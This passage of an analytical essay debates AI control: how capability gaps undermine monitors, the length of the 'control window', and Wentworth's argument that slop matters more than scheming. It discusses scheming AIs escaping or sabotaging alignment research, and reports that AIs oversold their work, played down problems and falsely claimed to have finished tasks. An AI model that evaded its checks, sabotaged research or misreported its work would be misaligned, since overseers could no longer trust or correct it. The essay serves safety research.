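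A developer can make a test more conservative by giving the testing team unrealistic advantages. Redwood Research's essay suggests that early AIs might pass a very conservative test, but that passing one will be too hard for transformatively useful AI. Considerable doubt would therefore remain about the systems that control is meant to make usable. Since q rises as the gap widens, a correction of 5% to 20% would be too small for a much stronger AI.

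Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a related objection in *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue with Greenblatt. He thinks there's a decent chance that an AI will be far more competent at pursuing its own aims than at anything its developers can get it to do in a test. His example is that language models are far better than humans at predicting the next word, but nobody can get that level of performance out of them on other tasks. Greenblatt replied that developers only need to draw out as much ability as the AI can draw out of itself, and current AIs aren't good at that either. He conceded that the problem could be "pretty bad", especially for wildly superhuman abilities.

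### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns a gap in ability into a chance of winning. If the attacker's rating is d points above the checker's, then

P(the checker wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A checker wins half the time against an equal opponent, 24% of the time when 200 points behind, about 9% when 400 points behind, and about 1% when 800 points behind.

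A checker with a 9% chance of catching a single bad action gets many chances if the AI's plan requires many such actions. If the AI needed 25 of them and the checks were independent, the checker would catch at least one about 91% of the time. This is a reason to expect control to weaken gradually. But the checks would probably not be independent, since a reviewer who misses something once is likely to miss it again.

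In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often an AI overseer would succeed against an attacker 400 Elo points above it in general ability. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With a 400-point gap, voters would prefer the stronger model about ten times in eleven. They then had models play four games against each other as overseer or attacker, gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, and based their estimate on the trends in these ratings.

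| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is much less encouraging than it looks. In the other three games, the overseer fails roughly nine times in ten, and the estimated success rates fall further as the capability gap widens.

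These numbers already include help from intermediate models. Engels and colleagues considered a form of bootstrapping in which each model that passes oversight then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each have only a 51% chance overall. The researchers tried chains of one to 20 steps and reported the best result, so a single jump across the whole gap would do no better. Control on its own has to make that jump, because it restrains a model without making it trustworthy enough to oversee the next one.

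A gap in general ability doesn't always produce an equal gap in performance at an oversight game. In the debates and the wargame, stronger attackers did hardly any better than weak ones, while overseers improved with general ability. In the coding game, attackers gained more from extra ability than reviewers did. More intelligence can also stop helping past some point. For example, two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw. At a task like that, a checker could keep up however capable the attacker became.

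The study is better evidence that a capability gap matters than of where control stops working. The researchers told the models to act as attackers, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The coding estimate is also hard to reconcile with the games the models played, in which even the strongest attackers hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. The estimates come from fitted straight lines and assume that neither side's ability levels off. A real developer would also restrict what the AI could do, and Engels and colleagues list control settings as future work.

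### Which superhuman skills would break control

In most fields, how far an AI surpasses humans makes no difference to control. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that human experts had not expected, but this ability put nobody in danger. Redwood Research's essay lists only a few fields in which such ability would be a serious problem: hacking, persuasion, and manipulating scientific results or conceptual arguments. Hacking threatens the computers that enforce the safeguards, and persuasion threatens the people who run them. Manipulated research threatens the evidence that developers use to decide whether they are safe.

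Even in these fields, being better than people is not enough to defeat control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are concerned with skills that are "qualitatively wildly superhuman". An AI has such a skill if a human team with good tools and months to study its action could not understand how it worked, whether the action looked mysterious or ordinary. An AI also has such a skill if it can do something the team could never have come up with in that time, even if they could understand it afterwards, provided the AI can do it without obviously spending a long time thinking.

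In this comparison, the humans have months to experiment and revise. Superhuman speed or quantity alone does not meet the standard. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the result may be manageable if an AI searches through millions of possibilities but people can properly judge each step.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris use protein design as an example of a problem control could not handle. Suppose a general-purpose AI can write down the formula for a useful new protein, the protein works in early trials, and no one can explain why. If the AI might be scheming, its developers have no way to check that widespread use of the protein is safe. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that control can't solve this unless the AI does the work in a way people can follow. One option is to keep the specialist knowledge in a separate tool, which a general AI would use as a human scientist does.

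### Why early useful AI might lack those skills

Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected the first transformatively useful AIs to be about as good as top human scientists. They thought developers could transform research by running huge numbers of copies of these AIs cheaply and quickly. An AI that was wildly superhuman at everything would have become transformatively useful at an earlier, weaker stage.

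That leaves the possibility of an AI that is ordinary in most respects but wildly superhuman at something dangerous. Developers could create one on purpose, but safety research and the other work they want from early AI don't seem to require it. They could also create one by accident, which the researchers took more seriously. The researchers argued that skill at hacking or persuasion should rise roughly in line with general ability, unless training concentrates on it. They also noted that language models had so far had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses as people. This might be partly because models learn by imitating human thought, and the researchers gave a 30% to 40% chance that much of early useful AI's ability would come from such imitation.

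They argued that persuading people may be harder than it looks, because natural selection has probably done more to help humans resist persuasion than to make them good at modern science. This was a response to the worry that language models, which learn from an enormous record of people talking to each other, might become dangerously persuasive before they are good at science. They also doubted that a model with human-level programming skill would notice unknown security flaws merely because it had read a great deal of code.

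These arguments are reasonable, but they rested on very few examples, because AI had only just become good enough for the comparison with people to be informative. Greenblatt and Shlegeris said so, and called the question one of their main uncertainties about control. They also warned that actions merely "quite hard to understand" would make the situation considerably worse, so control could run into difficulty well before any AI met their strict definition.

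### Persuasion in 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI or a person. In most of them, the persuader tried to change the participant's opinion on a British policy question.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, with prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual people was above the AI's average.

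The AI also increased donations more than professional fundraisers did. After talking to it, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than after an unrelated chat. The fundraisers increased the amount by about 7 pence.

This is superhuman persuasion in the ordinary sense, at least in text conversations with strangers, but it does not meet Greenblatt and Shlegeris's definition. Under that definition, a whole team has months, whereas the debaters argued alone and even the coached ones had only about 16 hours of paid preparation over six weeks. The AI's advantage also seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

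This is partly good news for control, because a developer can limit how quickly and at what length an AI communicates with the people checking it. But these limits also reduce how much work the developer gets from the AI.

The people in the study could hardly tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Professional reviewers who expect deception and have time to check facts should do better, but the experiments did not include any.

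Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop matters a good deal for politics but much less for control, which can fail even if a reviewer is wrong only at the moment of approving something.

The results do weaken an assumption behind the 2024 optimism. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Greenblatt suggested that AIs might find it very hard to turn a company's staff against one another if the company was actively watching for it. But he was explicitly talking about AIs with roughly human powers of persuasion.

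### Hacking and cryptography in 2026

AI's hacking skills have also grown quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws without human help in almost every piece of software its developers tried it on. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that the company would at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such thresholds are a company's own categories and don't show what a human team could have done in a few months, but they make it harder to assume that useful AI will be unremarkable at hacking.

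Cryptography allows a closer comparison, because experts have often spent years on the same problem. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in 60 hours, for about $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

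Two years of review missed the weakness, but the reviewers had many designs to examine, and a human team working on this one question for months might have found it. The model also worked in the open, with occasional guidance from a researcher, and people could understand and verify the attack once they had it. Anthropic describes the ability as at the level of top experts, which seems about right for these results.

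The same work shows how long checking can take. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not specialists in cryptography, who might have been quicker. But as far as anyone knows, the model was not trying to mislead them. An AI that was trying to get a false result accepted could make checking much harder.

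The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered the key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, draws the same distinction. Computer-checked proofs can help with subtler results such as the AES attack, but it often takes a human expert to confirm that the theorem has been stated properly. A weaker checker can therefore keep up for longer when results can be tried out. Much conceptual research on AI safety can't be, and it falls within the third of Redwood's problem areas.

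Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced the most serious findings on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, and the companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

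It is unclear whether this was wildly superhuman in the strict sense. The companies evidently understand the weaknesses well enough to say which standards are unaffected, which suggests that people can follow the results at least in part. But an AI could still meet the definition by finding, without visible effort, something that a human team could not have found in months. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how long the models worked and how much help they had. Anthropic and OpenAI have reasonably withheld their methods and the exact timelines because publishing them could help attackers.

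## How wide the control window is and how long it lasts

AI control only helps if AI becomes useful enough before it becomes too capable to control. In their 2024 essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris distinguish three thresholds: the points at which AI becomes very dangerous, transformatively useful, and uncontrollable. Very dangerous AI could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody takes countermeasures. Uncontrollable AI is so good at getting around control measures, or at sabotaging the tests of them, that controlling it is no longer feasible.

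Call the capability levels at which these things happen D, U and C. The control window runs from D to C, the range in which AI could take over without control measures but cannot with them. The plan needs

D < C and U < C

A wide window isn't enough if U lies just below C, because developers could spend most of it containing an AI that can't yet do the work they want.

The order of D and U matters less. If useful AI arrived before dangerous AI, developers could do the safety work with systems too weak to be dangerous, and they wouldn't need control for it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't expect useful AI to come first.

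### What supports the order, and what could reverse it

Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the useful jobs, such as aligning stronger systems and finding security holes, are about as hard as surviving independently and gaining power. An AI that greatly sped up these jobs would need broad knowledge, the ability to make complicated plans, skill at software and research, and a good understanding of its own situation. This argument is weaker for specialised tools. A program that only proved theorems might help safety research a lot without being able to run a business or deceive anyone.

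The case for U coming before C rests partly on the argument that early useful AI will lack wildly superhuman skills in areas such as hacking and persuasion. But an AI without such skills might still defeat every safeguard a company could afford. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are hopeful that it would not, though they admit that this is harder to justify briefly. They know of conditions under which an AI could defeat each measure they have considered. They are still hopeful because they worked through many cases and found it hard to see how an AI with little information and no chance to practise could defeat all of a careful company's measures at once.

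They compare the task to protecting Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that holds a fortune many people would like to steal. Its security staff keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them. An AI company has some advantages, since outside hackers can try again after a failure, while an AI caught once may not be able to. Even so, the two researchers think the AI company's problem is probably harder.

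The order would reverse if AI became good at breaking out before it became good at safety research. This might happen because training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the result. A computer can check whether a hacking attempt got into a system, but a new idea about alignment may take years to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

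People could supply the judgment and leave the rest to AI, which is roughly how AI companies work now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central to its research. This division of work is easier to control than full automation, but the humans limit how fast the research can go, so it may not give the roughly 30-fold speed-up that Greenblatt and Shlegeris have in mind.

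### Thirty years of research in fifteen months

Capability thresholds alone don't determine how much time developers would have. In 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that if developers built stronger AI as fast as possible, the first uncontrollable AI might arrive six months or a year after AI that is both controllable and transformatively useful. They thought this delay was reasonably likely to be too short.

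The researchers hoped to extend the window. They guessed that a small number of leading developers would reach transformatively useful AI one to three years before anyone else's AI posed a large risk, so the leaders could spend that time using controlled AI instead of building something stronger. The guess is about the group's lead over everyone else, so one careful company gains little if its nearest rival is a few months behind and doesn't wait. The researchers also hoped that controlled AI could help extend the window, for instance by helping governments assess risks and enforce restrictions.

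An example in their essay shows what the time is for. Suppose it would take a company 30 years, without AI help, to do enough research to make all earlier safety work obsolete. Suppose also that the company needs three months to set up its control measures and other safeguards. If s is the setup time, W is the research needed and k is the speed-up from AI, then

total time = s + W / k

At a speed-up of 30 times, the research takes one year and the total is 15 months. At 3,000 times, the research takes less than four days, but the setup still takes three months. An AI that works 100 times as fast therefore still needs about a fifth of the time to finish the whole job, and it might be far more dangerous. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Greenblatt and Shlegeris use it to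 argue that developers have little need to hurry to stronger AI.

The plan in this example takes fifteen months, longer than the six months to a year that they expected at full speed, so it fits only if developers slow down or do some of the work beforehand. If setup takes the first three months, finishing the research within a one-year window would require a 40-fold speed-up, and finishing within six months would require a 120-fold speed-up. If the safeguards were fully prepared beforehand, a 30-fold speed-up would be just enough for the one-year window.

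Some of the research may also be hard to speed up, because experiments take time to run and people take time to agree on what the results mean. If 5% of the 30 years of work had to be done at the ordinary pace, that part alone would take 18 months. The total would be about two years and eight months at 30 times the ordinary pace, and about 21 months even at 3,000 times.

A speed-up in AI research can also shorten the window itself. Let G be the capability research, in years at the unaided pace, that separates transformatively useful AI from uncontrollable AI. If AI speeds up safety research by kₛ and capability research by k𝒸, the safety work finishes in time only if

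s + W / kₛ < G / k𝒸

If both speed-ups are 30, G has to be more than 37.5 years. But a window of six months to a year at that speed would mean G is only 15 to 30 years. The developer would then have to limit capability research to somewhere between 12 and 24 times its normal speed while safety research went 30 times as fast. These numbers are invented and rest on a guess, but whatever the numbers, AI that helps both kinds of research equally doesn't put safety ahead. The developer has to direct more of the AI's work, and the chips it runs on, to safety.

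Current speed-ups are much smaller than 30 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capability progress at the company is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Doubling the speed of safety research would cut 30 years of work to 15, which is still too long for a one-year window.

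METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, though its staff were not confident about this. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra has said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also notes that many premises of such forecasts are hotly contested. If that naive reading were right, AI might pass through the whole control window before a company had finished the research in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example.

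### A rough conversion using METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the agents' success rates. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, based on how long a person would need, so an AI with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours.

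Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a control window covers a rise in time horizon by a factor R, and the doubling time is T, then

length of the window = T × log₂ R

An eightfold rise is three doublings, so a control window that wide would last about 11 months at the current pace. Nobody knows whether the window is that wide, so the example only illustrates how strongly its duration depends on the pace.

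| Rise in time horizon across the window | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 14 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 8 times | 21 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 16 times | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |

The last column shows the results if the speed of progress doubles again. Reversing the formula converts Greenblatt and Shlegeris's guess of six months to a year into a rise of roughly three to ten times at the current pace.

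The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. That would change the 11-month figure by about a month. The horizons themselves were less certain. One plausible kind of systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a bit more than four months of progress at the current pace. So even a developer that knew the time horizon at which control fails could misjudge the date by several months.

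The same multiple of the time horizon can also be a bigger step in difficulty at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose with task length about as regularly as METR assumes, which is mildly reassuring about recent progress.

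More seriously, the trend may not describe real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of its tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results a computer can score. The people in the comparison know as little about the project as a new hire would. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

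In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the benchmark trend with records that OpenAI and Google have published of their own staff's use of AI. In these records, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the benchmark gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If real research ability is growing at the slower rate, the window could last longer than 11 months, but useful AI would also be further away.

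None of these numbers measures how controllable an AI is. An AI could complete very long programming tasks and still be easy to supervise because people can read its reasoning. Another with a shorter time horizon could be exceptionally good at the one thing that defeats its safeguards. The end of the window also depends on trusted labour. If developers found a way to trust a stronger checking model, C would rise even though the time horizon of the supervised AI stayed the same. METR's trend covers public models, but a company's first uncontrollable AI could be one it has not released.

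### The case that the window is narrow and ends early

A 2026 LessWrong essay argues for the opposite priorities to Greenblatt and Shlegeris. Its author accepts that control is worth some effort but thinks alignment work is more promising, because the control window is probably narrow and probably closes early.

The author measures a window by the total amount of useful alignment research AI can do inside it. More capable AI does more research per month, so a window is worth more if it is wide and if it extends to high levels of capability. Suppose that AI's usefulness for research doubles every 3.6 months, in step with its time horizon. The last third of an 11-month window would then produce four-sevenths of the research, and a developer who lost control at the start of that third would lose that share.

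One illustration of the window's width uses made-up figures on a scale of intelligence points. Without any research on control, the weakest AI that could take over would have 200 points. Moderate effort, enough to get most of the available benefit, raises that threshold to 225, so the window is 25 points wide. The starting point is high because taking over the world is very hard. An AI would have to solve many problems that nobody trained it for, so any AI that could do it would already be a formidable opponent. Each further point that control research adds to the window means containing an even more capable opponent.

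The author thinks alignment is different because its difficulty comes from training methods and data, not from an intelligent opponent trying to make the developers fail. Better AI may require better methods, but the author expects this difficulty to grow more slowly than the AI's ability. The author also thinks current training is fairly tolerant of mistakes, because models first learn to imitate human text and examples of good behaviour, and it may take a great deal of trial-and-error training to erase what they learn. Any degree of alignment that keeps an AI from taking over counts as success in this comparison.

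The essay's author estimates that 5% to 6% of technical safety researchers work on control and 20% to 25% on alignment. At established organisations, that is about 40 people on control and 180 on alignment, out of 750. Adding independent researchers, fellows and university groups brings the totals to about 100 on control and 300 on alignment, out of 1,500. Alignment therefore has three to four and a half times as many people as control.

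From this the author arrives at a preferred ratio of about eight alignment researchers to each control researcher. The reasoning seems to go as follows. With equal staffing, an extra person would do about a quarter as much good on control as on alignment. Control has only about a quarter as many staff, which would make an extra person there four times as valuable, but the author expects control to run out of good ideas twice as fast and so reduces this factor to two. An extra person therefore now does about twice as much good on alignment, and doubling the ratio from roughly four to one to eight to one would make an extra person equally valuable in either field.

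The author doesn't want control to shrink. Keeping 40 people on control at established organisations would mean having 320 on alignment, 140 more than now. The extra people would come from other fields, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. The author also says that being wrong by a factor of two about the best ratio would not be a terrible mistake.

All these inputs are rough personal estimates, and changing them changes the result. If control work did half as much good as alignment work, rather than a quarter as much, the same method would give a ratio of four to one, which is about the current ratio.

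### Replies to the essay

One reply was that the essay puts the start of the useful period too late. An AI might have harmful long-term goals well before it could take over the world. It could sabotage alignment research or hide what it can do while its developers work on the next model. Control could stop some of this at 150 or 180 points on the invented scale, and the models that reach 200 might then be better aligned. Another commenter gave an example that doesn't involve scheming. If a model cheats on 10% of difficult research tasks, control measures might reduce that to 2%, which would make its work more useful long before the model is dangerous.

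These replies don't change the 25-point window. They add a different benefit, which the essay's method of counting mostly leaves out. This benefit is probably also the more dependable one, because the checkers are closer in ability to the AI they check.

Others thought the window was wider than the essay allows. One commenter argued that the situation becomes much more dangerous if an AI can run copies of itself inside the company without permission, because it can then plan unobserved for a long time. The commenter thought companies had a fair chance of preventing this. The author asked why it should be easier than stopping anything else a capable AI might try. The commenter conceded that it wasn't especially easy, and argued more generally that developers can limit an AI's opportunities to plan in secret and can examine suspicious actions.

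That commenter favoured three or four alignment researchers for each control researcher, and another leaned towards two or three. One reason was that AI companies already want alignment that works in the near term, because it improves their products, so outsiders add less by working on it too. The essay's author had not allowed for this, but agreed. If company researchers already worked at a ratio of 16 to one in favour of alignment, and outsiders as a group produced as much as they did, the outsiders would need a ratio of only about five to one to bring the whole field to eight to one.

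The author also worried that treating AIs as enemies might teach later models to behave like enemies, since they learn from text about how people treated earlier ones. A commenter doubted that a model so easily influenced would be much use, and thought developers could address the problem with less effort by being honest with their AIs about how much they suspect them. The author gave the worry some weight but did not think it justified abandoning control.

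The essay's complaint about unequal standards was better received. Its author argued that people often dismiss an alignment method because it might not work on superintelligence, yet accept that control only has to work for a while. If both only need to last until AI can take over the research, a method that aligns AI up to 250 points and then fails should also count as a success. One commenter admitted to applying this double standard and said the essay had made them reconsider their view that the field should mostly focus on control.

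The same commenter still rates control more highly than the author does, because they disagree about which opponent is tougher. The author sees control as a contest with a clever AI and alignment as an engineering problem. The commenter thinks alignment also has an opponent, the training process. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, and if the score is an imperfect measure of good behaviour, the model may learn to exploit the difference. On this view, a developer may do better against the AI than against the training process, and where alignment is hard, control could keep working long after alignment methods have failed.

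## The argument that most of the risk lies above the limit

Even if AI control works as well as its proponents hope, and the control window stays open long enough to use, John Wentworth thinks it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argues that preventing scheming by early transformatively useful AI would remove only a small part of the total risk.

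Wentworth accepts the capability limit that defenders of control state, but objects to how little control achieves below it. The main reason to want early AI is that it might solve the safety problems of stronger AI, and he thinks this is most likely to fail through honest mistakes, which control does nothing about. Defenders could reply that they never expected control to work on superintelligence, but that would not answer his objection.

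### Two stages of risk

Wentworth begins with a two-stage model that he calls somewhat oversimplified. Early transformative AI comes first, at roughly human level, and superintelligence follows. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves some hard technical problems before building it. He thinks nobody knows how to solve them yet.

Shlegeris argued for focusing on scheming because it is the main plausible source of catastrophe from the first AIs that are very dangerous or extremely useful. Wentworth objects that most of the risk of AI killing us comes from later AIs. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but says many researchers give that range for the whole risk from AI, which leaves out the risk from later AIs.

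In this model, a company could get through the first stage without any escapes or sabotage and be no closer to surviving the second, because that also takes a correct solution to the problems of superintelligence.

### How slop could lead to disaster

Wentworth thinks the most typical failure involves slop, which is AI work that looks right to its reviewers but is wrong, without any intent to deceive. In his scenario, a company builds an early transformative AI and notices that it greatly speeds up research. The company's alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and it gives a plausible but wrong answer. The team has only worked with much weaker AI and can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, but it concludes that the problem is solved. The company then lets its AI improve itself, and if anyone discovers the mistake, it is too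 late.

Wentworth describes several variants. In some, the company's leaders never ask for a solution, or want only the appearance of safety work, or oversee an organisation so unwieldy that it puts a simplified version of a good idea into practice. In others, the AI is sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear and coming up with clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. Researchers might ask it to criticise its own proposal and get a convincing defence with a fatal gap, because a convincing argument is easier to find than a correct one. Its answer could be wrong even if they had correctly established that the AI isn't scheming.

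A commenter objected that such an AI would also be solving old puzzles in physics and biology, so people would know that it could produce more than slop. Wentworth expects real breakthroughs where people can check the results, but also slop in alignment, where they can't. He blames the slop on training that rewards whatever evaluators approve of. Evaluators who can't judge the work properly have predictable biases, and an answer that suits those biases can outscore a better one.

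Another commenter thought an AI at least as good at alignment research as a human researcher would know when it was writing slop. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a language model might write excellent research in response to one prompt and imitate mediocre researchers in response to another, without considering what a better researcher would have written. Its training would not necessarily make it try to avoid this mistake.

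Greenblatt described something similar in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Redwood Research published in April 2026. He found that AIs often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. Having a second copy of the AI review the work helped, but the first copy's account of what it had done sometimes convinced the reviewer. Greenblatt did not think the AIs were sabotaging anything on purpose.

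He was mainly using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed, and was pushing them close to the limits of their abilities. He thought there was about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. But he thought something like it was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing one, a category that includes aligning a superintelligence.

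### More than two stages

Wentworth doubts that experience with early AI could teach developers how to handle superintelligence themselves, because he expects most current methods to fail after fairly small changes in how AI works. His example is an AI whose written reasoning grows from a short text into something like the record of a whole simulated society. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of it. Some part of the society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole was well aligned, and the words would be a poor guide to the system's effects. He points out that a charity's staff can talk constantly about reducing poverty while the charity does something quite different.

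He also considers a model with more stages between early AI and superintelligence. Smaller steps are not necessarily safer, because each generation must both avoid causing harm and help the next one solve the problems of the generation after that, all the way up to superintelligence.

Suppose there are five stages, each with a 20% risk of disaster. The chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If control halves the risk at the first stage only, the chance rises to 37%. A method that halved the risk at every stage would raise it to 59%. Control might help at more than one stage, since Shlegeris thinks it probably reduces the risk from moderately superintelligent AI too. If control halved the risk at the first three stages, the chance of getting through all five would be 47%.

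### How much control adds to the chance of survival

For the two-stage model, let p₁ be the chance that early AI causes a catastrophe, and p₂ the chance that superintelligence does, given that the world gets that far. Then

P(survival) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

A commenter on Wentworth's post illustrated this with made-up numbers, assuming that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of getting through whichever stage it was spent on. Spending it on control would cut p₁ from 10% to 5%, and spending it on alignment would cut p₂ from 99% to 98%. The first row of the table shows the results, and the second shows what happens if p₂ starts at 20% and alignment work halves it.

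| Risk from superintelligence (p₂) | Survival with no extra work | With p₁ halved to 5% | With p₂ reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% (p₂ = 98%) |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 81% (p₂ = 10%) |

In the first row, alignment work adds 0.9 percentage points and control adds 0.05, so alignment does 18 times as much good. The commenter still disagreed with Wentworth's conclusion, arguing that with the whole future at stake, even 0.05 of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion dollars, so the world should pay for both. That is a fair reply if money is the only constraint, but the 18-fold difference matters if the field has a limited number of good researchers.

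In the second row, control adds four points, 80 times as much as before. Alignment still adds more, at nine points, but the gap is now small enough that differences in difficulty could reverse the order. If halving p₂ took three times as much work as halving p₁, control would be the better use of effort.

Reducing p₁ multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor whatever the size of p₂. Halving p₁ from 10% to 5% multiplies it by about 1.06 in both rows. Perfect control, which would reduce p₁ to zero, would multiply it by 1/(1 − p₁), which is between 1.02 and 1.25 over Wentworth's range of 2% to 20% for successful scheming. Eliminating the second-stage risk would multiply the chance of survival by 100 in the first row, but by only 1.25 in the second.

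Wentworth's case is very strong if superintelligence is almost certain to be fatal and much weaker otherwise, but he says only that the probability is high. The 99% is the commenter's figure, and the assumption that a billion dollars would reduce it by one percentage point is also a guess. Another commenter thought that massive progress in alignment would be worth more than massive progress in control but would be harder to achieve.

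### Sabotage connects the two stages

The formula treats p₂ as a fixed number, but a scheming AI could raise it during the first stage. Suppose the AI causes no catastrophe itself but quietly ruins the research that its developers are relying on for the second stage. The stages are then no longer independent. Let a be the chance of such sabotage, given that the world survives the first stage. Let b be the risk from superintelligence if nobody has sabotaged the research, and c the risk if the AI has. Then

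P(survival) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − (1 − a)b − ac)

Suppose p₁ = 10%, a = 30%, b = 20% and c = 90%. The overall risk at the second stage then rises from 20% to 41%, and the chance of survival falls from 72% to 53%.

If control halves only the chance of an immediate catastrophe, the chance of survival rises to 56%. If it also halves the chance of sabotage, the chance of survival rises to 66%. Alignment work that halved b would instead raise it to 59%. In this example, control helps about twice as much as alignment work, but only if it reduces the risk of sabotage as well as immediate catastrophe.

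The example depends on a large gap between b and c, so honest research has to be much better than sabotaged research. If honest AIs would produce slop anyway, sabotage changes little. With b at 99% and c at 100%, survival starts at about 0.6%. Control that halves both first-stage risks raises it to 0.8%, while cutting b to 98% through alignment work raises it to 1.3%. Alignment work then does between three and four times as much good as control, rather than 18 times.

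### Shlegeris's reply

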